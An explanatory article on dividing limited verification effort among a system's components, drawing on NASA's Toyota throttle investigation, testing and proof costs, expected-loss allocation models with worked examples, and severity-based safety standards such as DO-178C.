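# How to allocate limited verification effort across the components of a system

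## Why a large system cannot be checked completely

Allocating verification effort means deciding which parts of a system get the most scrutiny when nobody has the time or money to scrutinise all of them. The problem arises in aircraft, reactors, cars and ordinary business software, because all of these now depend on programs too large for any team to examine in full. Engineers have proposed several rules for allocating the effort, and these often conflict. However, some facts about what checking can establish and how much time and money it takes are fairly settled.

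In 2010, after American drivers had reported Toyota cars accelerating on their own, the US road-safety regulator asked NASA whether the electronic throttle could be responsible. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011) concentrated on the 2005 Camry. That car's engine software had 1,761 source files and about 257,000 lines of code, excluding comments and blank lines, and the software team had roughly four months to study it. According to the software appendix, NASA received several versions of the program but studied mainly one for lack of time. The team reserved its most exhaustive analysis for the modules it thought most likely to cause unintended acceleration, which were those that read the pedal and other sensors and those that turn a desired throttle position into signals for the motor. The engineers reasoned that a bad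 sensor reading could pass for a good one, and that an error late in the calculation might go undetected by the monitoring software.

NASA's engineers found no path in the software that led to unintended acceleration. When the U.S. Department of Transportation published the result, Secretary Ray LaHood said that "the verdict is in" and that electronics had not caused the high-speed incidents. The engineers were more cautious, writing that no reasonable amount of analysis or testing could prove a modern car's electronics and software free of errors, and that the lack of proof against the throttle system "does not vindicate the system". Koopman (2014) noted in lecture slides on the case that the published analysis covered the main processor's software but not the software in a separate monitoring chip.

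### Terms

A component is any part of a system that someone can check separately, such as a module, a service, a dataset or a configuration file. Its specification states what it must and must not do. Verification, or checking, means gathering evidence that the component meets its specification. Validation means judging whether the specification itself is right. The Camry's engine computer, for example, was supposed to cut fuel and hold the engine below 2,500 revolutions per minute whenever either of two pedal sensors indicated a released pedal. Verifying that function means checking that the code does this. A component can pass verification and still fail validation, which in this case means judging whether 2,500 is a safe limit.

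A fault is a defect in a component, whether or not it has yet caused harm. A failure is an event in which the component behaves wrongly in use. NASA's engineers took apart a defective accelerator pedal and found two tin whiskers, hair-like crystals that grow from plated metal and conduct electricity. One had formed a partial short circuit between the sensor outputs. The other, of similar length, had not caused a short circuit, so it was a fault that had not yet led to a failure. A compromise occurs when an adversary deliberately corrupts or takes over a component. Impact is the size of the loss if a component fails or is compromised, including losses that spread through other components. Likelihood is the probability of a failure or compromise in a stated period or use.

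Thomas (2017) argues in the public lecture *Safety-Critical Systems* that it makes sense to speak of the likelihood of software failures, because the conditions that trigger a bug arrive unpredictably from the outside world, which makes the failures unpredictable too. Thomas is answering engineers who object to speaking of likelihood for software because a given bug produces the same wrong result every time the same conditions recur.

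### Four ways of checking

Testing means running a component on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the specification. A failed test normally reveals a fault and an input that triggers it, but a passed test shows only that the component gave the right answer for one input from one starting state. The effort required depends on how many cases there are, how long each takes to run, and how hard it is to determine the right answer.

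A human reviewer can notice problems that no existing test would trigger, including mistakes in the specification, but nobody can say afterwards what share of the faults the reviewer missed. Review also takes the time of people who understand the code. If a reviewer read 200 lines an hour, a rate assumed only for illustration, one pass through the Camry's source files would take about 1,280 hours, or 32 working weeks for one person. A team can divide that reading easily, but checking interactions is much harder to divide, because 1,761 files form about 1.5 million pairs and a fault may lie in the way two tasks write to the same variable. Toyota looked for this kind of interference mostly by hand, using a list of cases that a tool had generated.

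Automated static analysis uses a program to examine source code without running it and flag suspicious patterns, such as a variable that the code may read before giving it a value. NASA ran several analysers on the Camry software and got one warning of this type from a standard compiler in strict mode, 13 from the commercial tool Coverity and 22 from another commercial tool, CodeSonar. The two commercial tools' warnings showed no significant overlap overall, and the engineers recommended using more than one. Static analysis can at best show that certain classes of defect are absent (Klein and colleagues, 2014, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). Running the tools also takes little effort compared with judging their output. CodeSonar listed 962 possible buffer overruns, places where the program might write past the end of a block of memory, and someone has to decide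 which are real.

A formal proof is a mathematical argument, which a computer can check step by step, that the code meets its specification on every permitted input. Model checking, a related method that NASA applied to the throttle and sensor modules, explores every execution of a simplified model, so its conclusions are only as good as the model. A formal proof does not establish that the specification is right or that the proof's assumptions hold. The best-known example is seL4, a small kernel, which is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. According to *seL4*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, the original proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and the start-up code were all correct. The seL4 team later proved the translation into machine code as well, which reduced the proof's dependence on the compiler. The project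 still keeps functional and performance tests, partly to exercise code that the proof assumes is correct.

### The arithmetic of testing

Exhaustive testing is impractical even for small components. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. A machine running a billion tests a second would need about 585 years to try them all. A machine a thousand times faster would finish in seven months, but a third 32-bit input would multiply that time by 4.3 billion. Most real components also retain information from earlier inputs, so a tester would have to try sequences of inputs too.

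Engineers can instead run the system on a sample of inputs like those it will receive in service and infer a failure rate from the results. How long they must run it depends on the target rate. Aviation guidance uses a figure of about 10^-9 per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition, and Thomas gives one explanation for this figure. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10^7 hours. If each aircraft has ten systems, and each system has ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, the rate for each condition must stay near 10^-9 per hour for none to be expected in the life of the fleet.

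Suppose each input has a small, constant probability p of triggering a failure, and the system receives K inputs an hour. The chance of surviving t hours without a failure is (1 − p)^(Kt), which is very close to e^(−λt), where λ = Kp is the failure rate per hour. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than λ, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system with that rate would have had at most a 5% chance of completing it:

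e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For λ = 10^-9, testing would take about 3 × 10^9 hours. Running many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but not enough.

| Target failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed (95% confidence) | One copy running | 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 10^-5 | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10^-7 | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
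| 10^-9 | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

The classic statement of this difficulty is *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993). They took a slightly stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10^-9 over a ten-hour mission, and calculated that with 10,000 copies on test, the expected wait for a single failure would be 114 years. They then examined two ways around the problem.

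The first is to extrapolate. Testers find and repair bugs, watch the failure rate fall, and project the trend forward. Butler and Finelli applied this to data from an earlier experiment in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to below 0.001 over six bug removals. If the trend held, the program would reach the target after 23 removals, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing because it would so rarely cause a failure.

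The other way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written, ran each on a million inputs, and saw far more coincident failures than independence predicts. Testers also cannot confirm independence at the failure rates that matter. Butler and Finelli point out that if coincident failures occur at a rate of 10^-7 per hour, a hundred years of testing will most likely show none. They concluded that engineers must either settle for more modest reliability requirements or give up measuring reliability by experiment.

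Those who make this argument acknowledge that a system may be measurable if it receives inputs rarely and testers can exercise it much faster than real time. Thomas reports that certifying the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor required a failure probability of only 10^-3 each time the reactor called on it. By his rule, showing this at 99% confidence takes about 4,600 failure-free trials. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, holds that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". The dispute is therefore about how high a level of reliability can be measured, and a failure rate of 10^-9 an hour for a fast, continuously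 running system is well beyond that limit.

Such statistics also depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Thomas names three: future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs, testers must have detected every dangerous failure, and nobody may have changed the software in the meantime. Toyota reported about 11 million hours of module-level software testing between 2005 and 2010. Even if all those hours were failure-free and met every condition, they would support a failure rate of about 2.7 × 10^-7 an hour, about 270 times worse than the aviation figure.

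### The price of proof

Proof avoids the limits of sampling but requires skilled labour, which the seL4 team recorded unusually well. Klein and colleagues report that designing, writing and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, while proving that it meets its specification took 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 person-years went into reusable tools and libraries, and about eleven into proofs specific to this kernel. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts 200,000 lines of proof for 7,500 verified lines of C.

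Student projects and an attempt to port the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the main work on the proof of that code began. The proof uncovered another 144, mostly simple mistakes such as typing errors and misreadings of the specification.

The seL4 team expected that proving a second kernel of the same kind would take only about six person-years. At the same rate per line of code, proving the Camry's engine software would take roughly 200 person-years, and probably more, because the seL4 team designed its kernel with proof in mind. Changes to the code require further proof work. Small local optimisations took little effort to re-prove, but one new feature that touched less than 5% of the code invalidated so many established properties that repairing the proof took about a person-year. The published seL4 figures are for work by human experts, and AI-written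 proofs may reduce the effort.

Practitioners already ration verification. Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025), in *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, interviewed 30 practitioners and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-two of the 29 named the criticality of the software, which some industries formalise as criticality levels, as a key criterion for deciding when proof is useful. Eleven said that proof is feasible only where the requirements are well defined. The researchers recommend concentrating on a system's critical components, but concede that current techniques generally give strong guarantees only when the whole system is verified. Anyone who follows that advice accepts some unexamined risk in the other components in exchange for better evidence about the critical ones, and still has to decide where to spend the remaining effort.

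## How to compare the value of checking different components

One more hour of checking does the most good on the component where it most reduces expected loss, which is the likelihood of failure multiplied by its impact. This reduction is the marginal benefit of checking that component. It can be small even when a failure would have an enormous impact, either because the component is already very unlikely to fail or because its faults are hard to find. To compare marginal benefits, a planner needs to estimate how quickly checking lowers each component's likelihood of failure.

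### The expected-loss model

Suppose a component causes a loss I if it fails. Before any checking, it has a probability p0 of containing a fault that will make it fail in the period of interest. In the simplest common model, each further hour of checking removes the same fraction of the remaining probability, so that after t hours

p(t) = p0 · e^(−bt)

The number b measures how quickly checking works. With b = 0.1 per hour, the probability halves about every seven hours. The model also assumes that the team repairs every fault it finds without adding new ones.

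The team has T hours for all the components together and wants to minimise the total expected loss, which is the sum of I · p0 · e^(−bt) over the components. Each component has its own I, p0, b and t. Differentiating one term of the sum with respect to t gives the rate at which checking reduces that component's expected loss:

marginal benefit = b · I · p0 · e^(−bt)

If the marginal benefit is higher for one component than for another that is also receiving time, the team can lower the total by moving a few minutes from the second to the first. The move narrows the gap, because the marginal benefit of each component falls as its time increases. No such improvement remains once every component that receives time has the same marginal benefit, m. Solving for t gives

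t = (1/b) · ln(b · I · p0 / m)

and the planner finds m by requiring the times to add up to T. A larger budget means a lower m.

When b · I · p0 is smaller than m, the formula gives a negative time, so the component gets zero. Even its first hour of checking would remove less expected loss than the last hour spent elsewhere. The component may still carry a good deal of risk that would take a lot of checking to remove.

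The mathematics is older than the software problem. Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, traces it to Bernard Koopman (not the Koopman who lectured on Toyota), who in 1946 wrote up US Navy studies of how to search for an object at sea. A searcher who sweeps a strip of width W along a random path of length L within an area A misses a target there with probability e^(−WL/A). The probability is exponential because the path consists of many short segments, each with a small, independent chance of passing over the target, and some of them cover water the searcher has already crossed. In Koopman's solution too, a region gets no effort if the probability of finding the target there, per unit of area, falls below a threshold.

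Checking often comes in levels rather than hours, for example no review, one reviewer, or one reviewer and a static analyser. The condition then compares neighbouring levels, and the next level is worth adding if its extra cost is no greater than the extra loss it prevents. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives this rule for chains of AI language-model steps that each work on the previous step's output. *Odds Law* (2026), which measures reliability by the odds of a correct result, reaches a similar condition for multi-stage processes, which is that every stage should give the same gain in log-odds per unit of cost.

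### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, there are 20 hours to check a system with three components. Component A would do the most harm if it failed, but it fails least often and its faults take the longest to find. Component C fails most often, does the least harm and is the quickest to check. Component B falls between them on all three measures.

| Component | Impact I | Initial probability p0 | Rate b per hour | Initial expected loss | Initial marginal benefit per hour | Optimal hours | Expected loss left |
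|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 10 | 1.0 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| B | 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20 | 4.0 | 10.6 | 2.4 |
| C | 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Total | | | | 33 | | 20 | 8.8 |

The optimal hours must sum to 20. Adding the three formulas for t gives 6.58 − 18.33 · ln m = 20, so m is about 0.48. At the optimum, further checking of any of the three components would initially reduce expected loss by about 0.48 per hour. The expected loss left in each component is m/b, so the component that responds most slowly to checking has the most left.

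Other ways of dividing the same 20 hours do worse, by very different margins:

| Allocation | Hours on A, B, C | Expected loss left |
|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 7.3, 10.6, 2.1 | 8.8 |
| Proportional to initial expected loss | 6.1, 12.1, 1.8 | 9.0 |
| Equal split | 6.7, 6.7, 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Everything on B | 0, 20, 0 | 13.4 |
| Proportional to impact | 18.0, 1.8, 0.2 | 18.4 |
| Everything on A | 20, 0, 0 | 24.4 |

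With a budget of 20 hours, dividing the time in proportion to expected loss comes within about 2% of the optimum and requires no estimate of b. It does less well on a small budget. With five hours, the best plan spends all of them on B and leaves an expected loss of 20.4, while the proportional split leaves 22.1.

The best use of an hour changes as the work proceeds. B's marginal benefit starts at 4.0 and falls to 1.0, A's starting value, after 6.9 hours of checking, so the first 6.9 hours all go to B. A and B then share the time until C joins after 8.5 hours in total. Each later hour is split into about 33 minutes for A, 16 for B and 11 for C, and A has the largest share of the total once the budget exceeds 32 hours.

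A larger budget never requires spending less time on any component. Engler describes the same additive property in naval search, where the best plan for a large effort is the best plan for part of it, followed by the best plan for the rest, given that the first part has not found the target. A team that trusts its estimates can therefore start work before it knows its final budget by always choosing the component with the highest current marginal benefit.

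### When an estimate is wrong

The plan depends on p0, which is hardest to estimate for components that rarely fail. Suppose A's p0 is really 0.1 instead of 0.01. The old plan then leaves an expected loss of 52.1. A planner who knew the true figure would spend 16.4 hours on A, 3.6 on B and none on C, which would reduce the expected loss to 32.1.

Smaller errors in p0 matter much less, because p0 enters the formula for t through a logarithm. If A's true probability is 0.02, the old plan leaves 13.6, compared with 12.9 for the new optimum. An error in b can also have little effect. If checking A works only half as fast as the planner believed, the old plan leaves 10.9, compared with a best possible 10.8. The best plan then spends less time on A, because each hour there achieves less.

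A planner who thinks A's probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.1 can use the average, 0.055, because expected loss is proportional to p0. The resulting plan gives A 14.4 hours and B 5.6. If 0.01 is right, the expected loss is 11.9, which is 3.1 higher than under the plan made for 0.01. If 0.1 is right, it is 33.2, which is 18.9 lower than under that same plan. A large error in the estimate for a high-impact component is therefore worth allowing for even when the planner thinks it no more likely than not.

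*Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) addresses a related uncertainty about the operational profile, or how often users exercise each function. It uses robust optimisation, which finds plans that hold up across a range of possible values. It also accounts for how far reliability may differ from what was expected, since testers may dislike that risk. The method becomes slow for systems with hundreds of modules.

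### The same rule applied to failure rates

Lyu, Rangarajan and van Moorsel (2002), in *Optimal Allocation of Test Resources for Software Reliability Growth Modeling*, solved a closely related problem in work that began at Bell Labs. They asked how to divide testing time among software components so as to minimise the sum of the components' failure rates. Their main curve is the exponential reliability-growth model, in which testing and debugging a component for a time d lowers its failure rate from λ0 to

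λ(d) = λ0 · e^(−βd)

Here β corresponds to b. The basic version has no term for impact, so every failure counts equally. The marginal benefit of testing a component is β · λ0 · e^(−βd), which is β times its current failure rate, λ. The best plan for a fixed testing budget therefore makes β · λ equal across all components that receive testing time. An equal split is optimal in general only if the components have the same initial failure rate and the same β.

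Lyu and colleagues also solve the reverse problem, in which the system must reach a target failure rate in the least testing time. For this version they write out a procedure for discarding components:

1. Rank the components by how fast the first moment of testing lowers their failure rates, which for the exponential curve means by β · λ0.
2. Solve the problem as if every component received some testing.
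3. If the lowest-ranked component comes out with a negative time, set its time to zero, remove it from the calculation and solve again.
4. Stop when no negative time remains.

The procedure is valid for any growth curve on which more testing always lowers the failure rate, but by less and less. It also works for a fixed budget. In the three-component example with A's probability raised to 0.1, solving for all three components gives C −2.1 hours. Removing C and solving again gives the 16.4 and 3.6 hours for A and B.

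To illustrate the method, Lyu and colleagues invented a telephone-switching system with five components and four types of call, and weighted the call types by how often they occur. The scheduling component gets no testing time when the budget is small, but more than any other component when the budget is large. Component A in the three-component example follows the same pattern.

Huang, Lo and colleagues, in *Optimal Allocation of Testing Resources for Modular Software Systems*, include importance explicitly by minimising the sum of v · a · e^(−rW), where a is the number of faults expected in a module at the start, r the rate at which testing finds them, W the effort spent and v the weight given to removing a fault from that module. Replacing v with I, a with p0 and r with b gives the expected-loss formula. In one of their examples, 50,000 person-hours divided among ten modules cut the weighted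 number of faults from 514 to 172, and three modules received no hours. Two modules started with 39 expected faults each, but one got 7,825 hours and the other none, because a fault in the first carried nearly seven times the weight and testing found faults there about 1.5 times as fast.

*Optimal Testing Resource Allocation, and Sensitivity Analysis in Software Development* (Huang and Lyu, 2005) tests how much errors in the estimates would change the plan for the same ten modules. Raising the expected number of faults in one module by 40% raised its optimal effort by only 12%, from 6,254 to 7,011 hours, and reduced the effort for any other module by less than 3%. This stability again comes from the logarithm. But Huang and Lyu tested changes only up to 40%, and estimates for rarely failing components can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They also say that the data behind such estimates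 are often sparse.

A component's size can affect both its importance and the effort it needs. In the lecture slides *Optimal Reliability Allocation*, Malaiya assumes that larger blocks of code run for a larger share of the time and that an hour of testing improves them less. The two effects cancel, and the optimal plan brings every tested block to the same failure rate. In an example with five blocks of 1,000 to 20,000 lines, that plan reaches a system failure rate of 0.04 per unit of time. Splitting testing time equally among the blocks leaves the rate above 0.05, even with somewhat more total testing time.

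### Where the assumptions fail

The model adds up separate losses, so it assumes that each component's failure causes its own loss and that checking one component does not affect the others. The sum is still correct if faults in two components tend to occur together, but it is wrong if a loss arises only from a combination of components. Lyu and colleagues allow for such combinations by adding a failure rate for each interacting pair, which testers estimate by running the two components together. They regard failures involving three or more components as usually rare. A program with as many files as the Camry's may have too many pairs to measure. *Architecture-Guided Test Resource Allocation Via Logic* (2021) describes the links between modules as a continuing difficulty for methods based on growth curves, and instead uses a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of component failures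 that would bring down the system.

The answer changes more sharply when a component has a backup. If a loss occurs only when both fail, and the failures are independent, the expected loss is proportional to e^(−b₁t₁) × e^(−b₂t₂). The best plan is then to spend all the effort on whichever of the two has the higher b. This depends on the failures being independent, which Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program gives reason to doubt.

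Components also interact when one passes its errors to the next. Suppose each step in a long chain corrupts 5% of the good work it receives, and a check before each step catches 10% of the incoming errors. In the model of *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, the share of corrupt work levels off at about 34%. Raising the catch rate to 50% lowers that share to 21% after one step and eventually to under 10%, because later steps receive cleaner work. A marginal calculation that considers only one step therefore leaves out nearly half the benefit.

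The exponential curve is an assumption about how returns diminish. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, thought it fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other uses. Evidence from fuzzing, which tests a program with automatically generated inputs to provoke failures, suggests a different curve. Böhme and Falk, in *Fuzzing*, found that each additional bug discovered in a fixed time may require doubling the number of machines. If so, the yield of one more machine is roughly inversely proportional to the number already running. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) likewise models the discovery of security vulnerabilities with a power law, under which some vulnerabilities take a very long time to find.

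The choice between an exponential and a power-law curve matters most late in testing. Suppose the probability of a remaining fault halves in the first seven hours. After 70 hours, it is about a thousandth of its starting value on an exponential curve, but one eleventh on a simple power-law curve, 1/(1 + t/7), where t is hours of testing. A team that fits an exponential to its early results could stop checking an important component much too soon.

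Returns can also depend on which checks the team has already run. *VStress* (2026), which covers repeated automated checks with correlated errors, holds that an extra check is useful only for the information that earlier ones have not supplied. A second reviewer who tends to miss the same errors as the first therefore adds less than their own record suggests. *Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated several ways of allocating fuzzing sessions. The strategy with the highest rate of triggering vulnerabilities, 2.78%, used 680 sessions for each vulnerability found, while another reached 2.32% with 180 sessions for each.

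Much of the value of a formal proof often comes only when the proof is complete. Ten person-years spent on a proof that needs twenty may uncover some defects but won't provide the guarantee. A planner therefore can't find the best plan by shifting small amounts of effort between components, and has to compare the finished proof with everything else the same money could buy.

The model also fixes the plan in advance, although a team can revise its likelihood estimates and reallocate its effort as test data arrive. It treats the likelihood p0 as a property of the component alone, but an attacker who can see which components went unchecked may choose to attack those.

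Finally, the model requires one number for each loss. Deaths, leaked records and a day without service must be measured on the same scale, and people can reasonably disagree about how to do that. The calculation uses only the product of I and p0, so a tenfold disagreement about how bad A's failure would be changes the plan as much as a tenfold error in its probability. Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 10. The optimal plan in the example leaves A with a 0.48% chance of failing, while spending all 20 hours on A would reduce that to 0.14%. An operator who could not survive A's failure might prefer the second plan, even though its total expected loss is nearly three times as high.

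## The case for letting severity of harm set the effort

Under most software safety standards, engineers grade each component by the worst harm its failure could cause, not by how likely it is to contain a fault. This grade, the criticality level, determines which checks the developers must carry out. Software that could bring down an aircraft gets the full set of checks even if everyone on the project believes it is already correct.

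Civil aviation applies the rule most directly in DO-178C, a 2011 document by the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts DO-178C as a way to show that software meets its safety regulations (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017), and the European regulator, EASA, does the same in *AMC 20-115D*. Manufacturers may propose another method, but those who use the FAA's must follow it in all applicable respects.

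### From an aircraft function to a level

Thrust reversers slow an aircraft after landing by redirecting its engines' thrust forwards. Suppose a computer decides when to release them. Before anyone writes the software, engineers list the ways this function could go wrong and work out how each would affect the aircraft and the people on board. According to *DO-178C demystified*, a briefing from LDRA, which sells testing tools, this hazard analysis is covered in a companion document, ARP4754B, on the development of whole aircraft systems.

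If the reversers fail to deploy after landing, the aircraft takes longer to stop, but the crew still has the wheel brakes. If one deploys in the air, the crew may lose control. That happened to Lauda Air Flight 004 in 1991, and all 223 people on board died. The engineers then put each failure condition into one of five categories. Sofema Aviation Services (2023) defines a catastrophic condition as one that would cause multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft. A minor condition requires only crew actions well within the crew's capabilities (Bentley, 2024).

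The worst condition determines the level, so the release software is level A. A separate program that only records how often the reversers operate might be level D or E, provided its faults cannot affect the release software. Designers can sometimes lower a component's level by adding an independent backup.

| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent checker | Coverage added at this level |
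|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Decision coverage |
| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Statement coverage |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | Requirements coverage |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

These counts come from *DO-178C Guidance* by Rapita Systems, also a tool vendor. Other published tables give the same total number of objectives but list 30, 18, 5 and 2 as needing an independent checker, someone who did not develop the item.

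An objective is something the developers must show, and DO-178C largely lets them choose how. At level D, for example, they must show that tests cover all the high-level requirements, which describe what the software should do. From level C upwards, tests must also cover the low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to code from. Level C has more than twice as many objectives as level D because checkers must examine the design and the code as well as the software's outward behaviour.

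### What the coverage criteria demand

Engineers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests exercised. Code that never ran may indicate a missing test, a missing requirement or a function that nobody asked for. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, stress that coverage measures how thorough the testing is and is not a way of testing. They explain the coverage criteria with the expression "A or B", but a slightly longer expression shows more of the differences between them.

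Suppose the software should release the reversers when

A and (B or C)

is true, where A means that the pilot has selected reverse thrust, B that the left wheels are on the ground, and C that the right wheels are.

Statement coverage requires every statement in the program to run at least once. A single test with A, B and C all true runs the statement that releases the reversers. The test would still pass if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and".

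Decision coverage requires the whole expression to be true in at least one test and false in at least one other. Two tests are enough, one with all three conditions true and one with all three false. Faulty code that checked only A and ignored the wheels would pass both tests, but it would release the reversers in flight if the pilot selected them.

Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests do this:

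| Test | A: reverse selected | B: left wheels down | C: right wheels down | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Release |
| 2 | False | True | False | Do not release |
| 3 | True | False | False | Do not release |
| 4 | True | False | True | Release |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. Test 3 catches the code that ignores the wheels, and test 2 catches the mistaken "or".

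These four tests can still miss a fault. If the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the code gives the right answer in all four tests, and the tests achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code too. But it would release the reversers whenever the right wheels were on the ground, including during take-off. A test with A false and C true would reveal the mistake. MC/DC does not require that test, though a tester working from the requirement might well write it.

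Trying all eight combinations would be easy here, but an expression with n conditions has 2^n combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests. Hayhurst and colleagues report a count of about 20,000 logical expressions in the software of five level A airborne systems. About 81% had only one condition, so decision coverage already tested them completely. Two had 36 or more conditions. At 100 tests a second, running every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC could need as few as 37 tests.

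Level A also requires a check on the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions. If the compiler adds instructions that nobody can trace to the source code, the developers must verify those separately. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests covering every source statement may exercise 75% or less of the resulting machine-level statements.

### How other standards assign the grade

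Standards in other industries also fix the checks by grade, but several of them consider more than severity when assigning it.

| Standard and edition | Field | Grades, lowest to highest | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178C (2011) | Civil aircraft | E to A | Severity |
| IEC 62304 (2006, amended 2015) | Medical devices | A to C | Severity, after allowing for protections outside the software |
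| ISO 26262 (2018) | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability |
| IEC 61508 (2010) | Industrial equipment | SIL 1 to 4 | The risk reduction needed, which depends on severity and on how often harm could arise |
| MIL-STD-882E (2012, changed 2023) | US military systems | 5 to 1 | Severity and degree of software control |

In ISO 26262, exposure means how often a vehicle is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability means how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A failure that could kill gets the top safety grade, D, if the situation is common and the harm is hard to avoid. If the situation is very rare, the same failure gets at most an A, the lowest of the four grades.

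MIL-STD-882E grades software partly by how much authority it has. When the worst outcome is catastrophic, software that acts on its own gets grade 1, the strictest, while software that only supplies information for an operator's decisions gets grade 3.

IEC 61508 sets numerical targets for how reliably a safety function must work, but for software it mainly prescribes techniques. According to Ganssle, it highly recommends coding standards at every safety integrity level, recommends formal methods at levels 2 and 3, and highly recommends them at level 4.

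The extra factors describe the circumstances in which the software operates, not how likely it is to contain a fault. IEC 62304 goes furthest in avoiding an estimate of that likelihood, by having manufacturers assume that the software will fail.

### What each level costs

The most detailed figures by level come from a Eurocontrol report of about 2009 on certifying aircraft radio equipment. Koopman (2018), in *Cost of highly safety critical software*, relays the report's estimates of the lines of code developers produce in a day, which the report attributes to industry experience. The last column applies these estimates to a program as large as the Camry's engine software, assuming the rates are per person and a person works 220 days a year.

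| Level | Lines of code per day | Person-years for 257,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3–12 | 97–389 |
| B | 8–20 | 58–146 |
| C | 15–40 | 29–78 |
| D | 25–64 | 18–47 |

On these figures, a line of level A code takes roughly five to eight times as much work as a line of level D code. Level A takes about twice as much work as level B, although it has only two more objectives. MC/DC and the additional independent checks probably account for part of that difference. Hayhurst and Veerhusen's *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* reports a survey in which many developers called the cost of meeting the MC/DC requirement exorbitant.

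The estimates cover all of the development work, not just the checking, and level A software may be harder to write. Koopman notes that other cost models in the same report are less pessimistic. He also says that good teams write up to 16 lines a day of critical software on which no lives depend, a rate within the range for level B. GrammaTech's *Making Safety-Critical Software Development Affordable with Static Analysis* (2023) gives about five lines a day for safety-critical software in general, but takes the figure from a paper published in 2000.

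Estimates for other standards vary widely. Solcept, an engineering firm, cites a suggestion that ASIL C, the second-highest safety grade for cars, multiplies the effort by five to eight and ASIL D by ten or more. Ganssle cites a calculation that SIL 3, the second-highest level in IEC 61508, takes only about 1.7 times the effort of an ordinary product. Solcept treats SIL 3 and ASIL C as roughly comparable, so the two estimates differ by a factor of about three or more. Most of the published figures come from companies that sell tools or services for meeting the standards.

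### Why severity instead of likelihood

Supporters of severity grading argue that nobody can credibly estimate a program's probability of failure before it enters service. This is true for the failure rates required in aviation, which Butler and Finelli showed are far too low to confirm by testing. Hayhurst and colleagues go too far when they write that the statistical methods used to judge the quality of physical devices do not apply to software, since the target for Sizewell B's protection software was modest enough to test. Engineers also usually find it easier to agree that a thrust reverser deploying in flight could kill everyone on board than to agree on whether the chance is one in a million or one in a billion.

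Relying on a wrong estimate of a fault's likelihood can also lead to a larger expected loss than ignoring likelihood. In the earlier three-component example, if engineers plan for a 1% chance of a fault in component A and the chance is actually 10%, the expected loss is 52.1. Dividing the hours in proportion to impact would lower it to 33.3. But planning for the average of the two probabilities does slightly better than dividing by impact if the chance is 10%, and much better if it is 1%. The argument for ignoring likelihood is therefore strongest when engineers cannot give even a rough range for it.

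The expected-loss model also gives the severity rule some support. Under the best plan, every component that receives any checking ends with a failure probability of m/(b · I), where m is the shared marginal benefit, b the speed of checking and I the impact. This result does not depend on the initial probability, p0, so if checking works equally fast everywhere, the target for each checked component should depend only on severity. Aviation's targets have this form. Rapita Systems lists maximum failure rates of 10^-5 for major conditions, 10^-7 for hazardous ones and 10^-9 for catastrophic ones, which would fit the model if each category were a hundred times worse than the one below it.

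But p0 still determines how much work a component needs to reach its target. Nobody can measure such low failure rates in software, so DO-178C prescribes the work instead and does not treat completing it as proof of any particular rate. A component that started nearly faultless therefore gets the same objectives as one that started full of faults.

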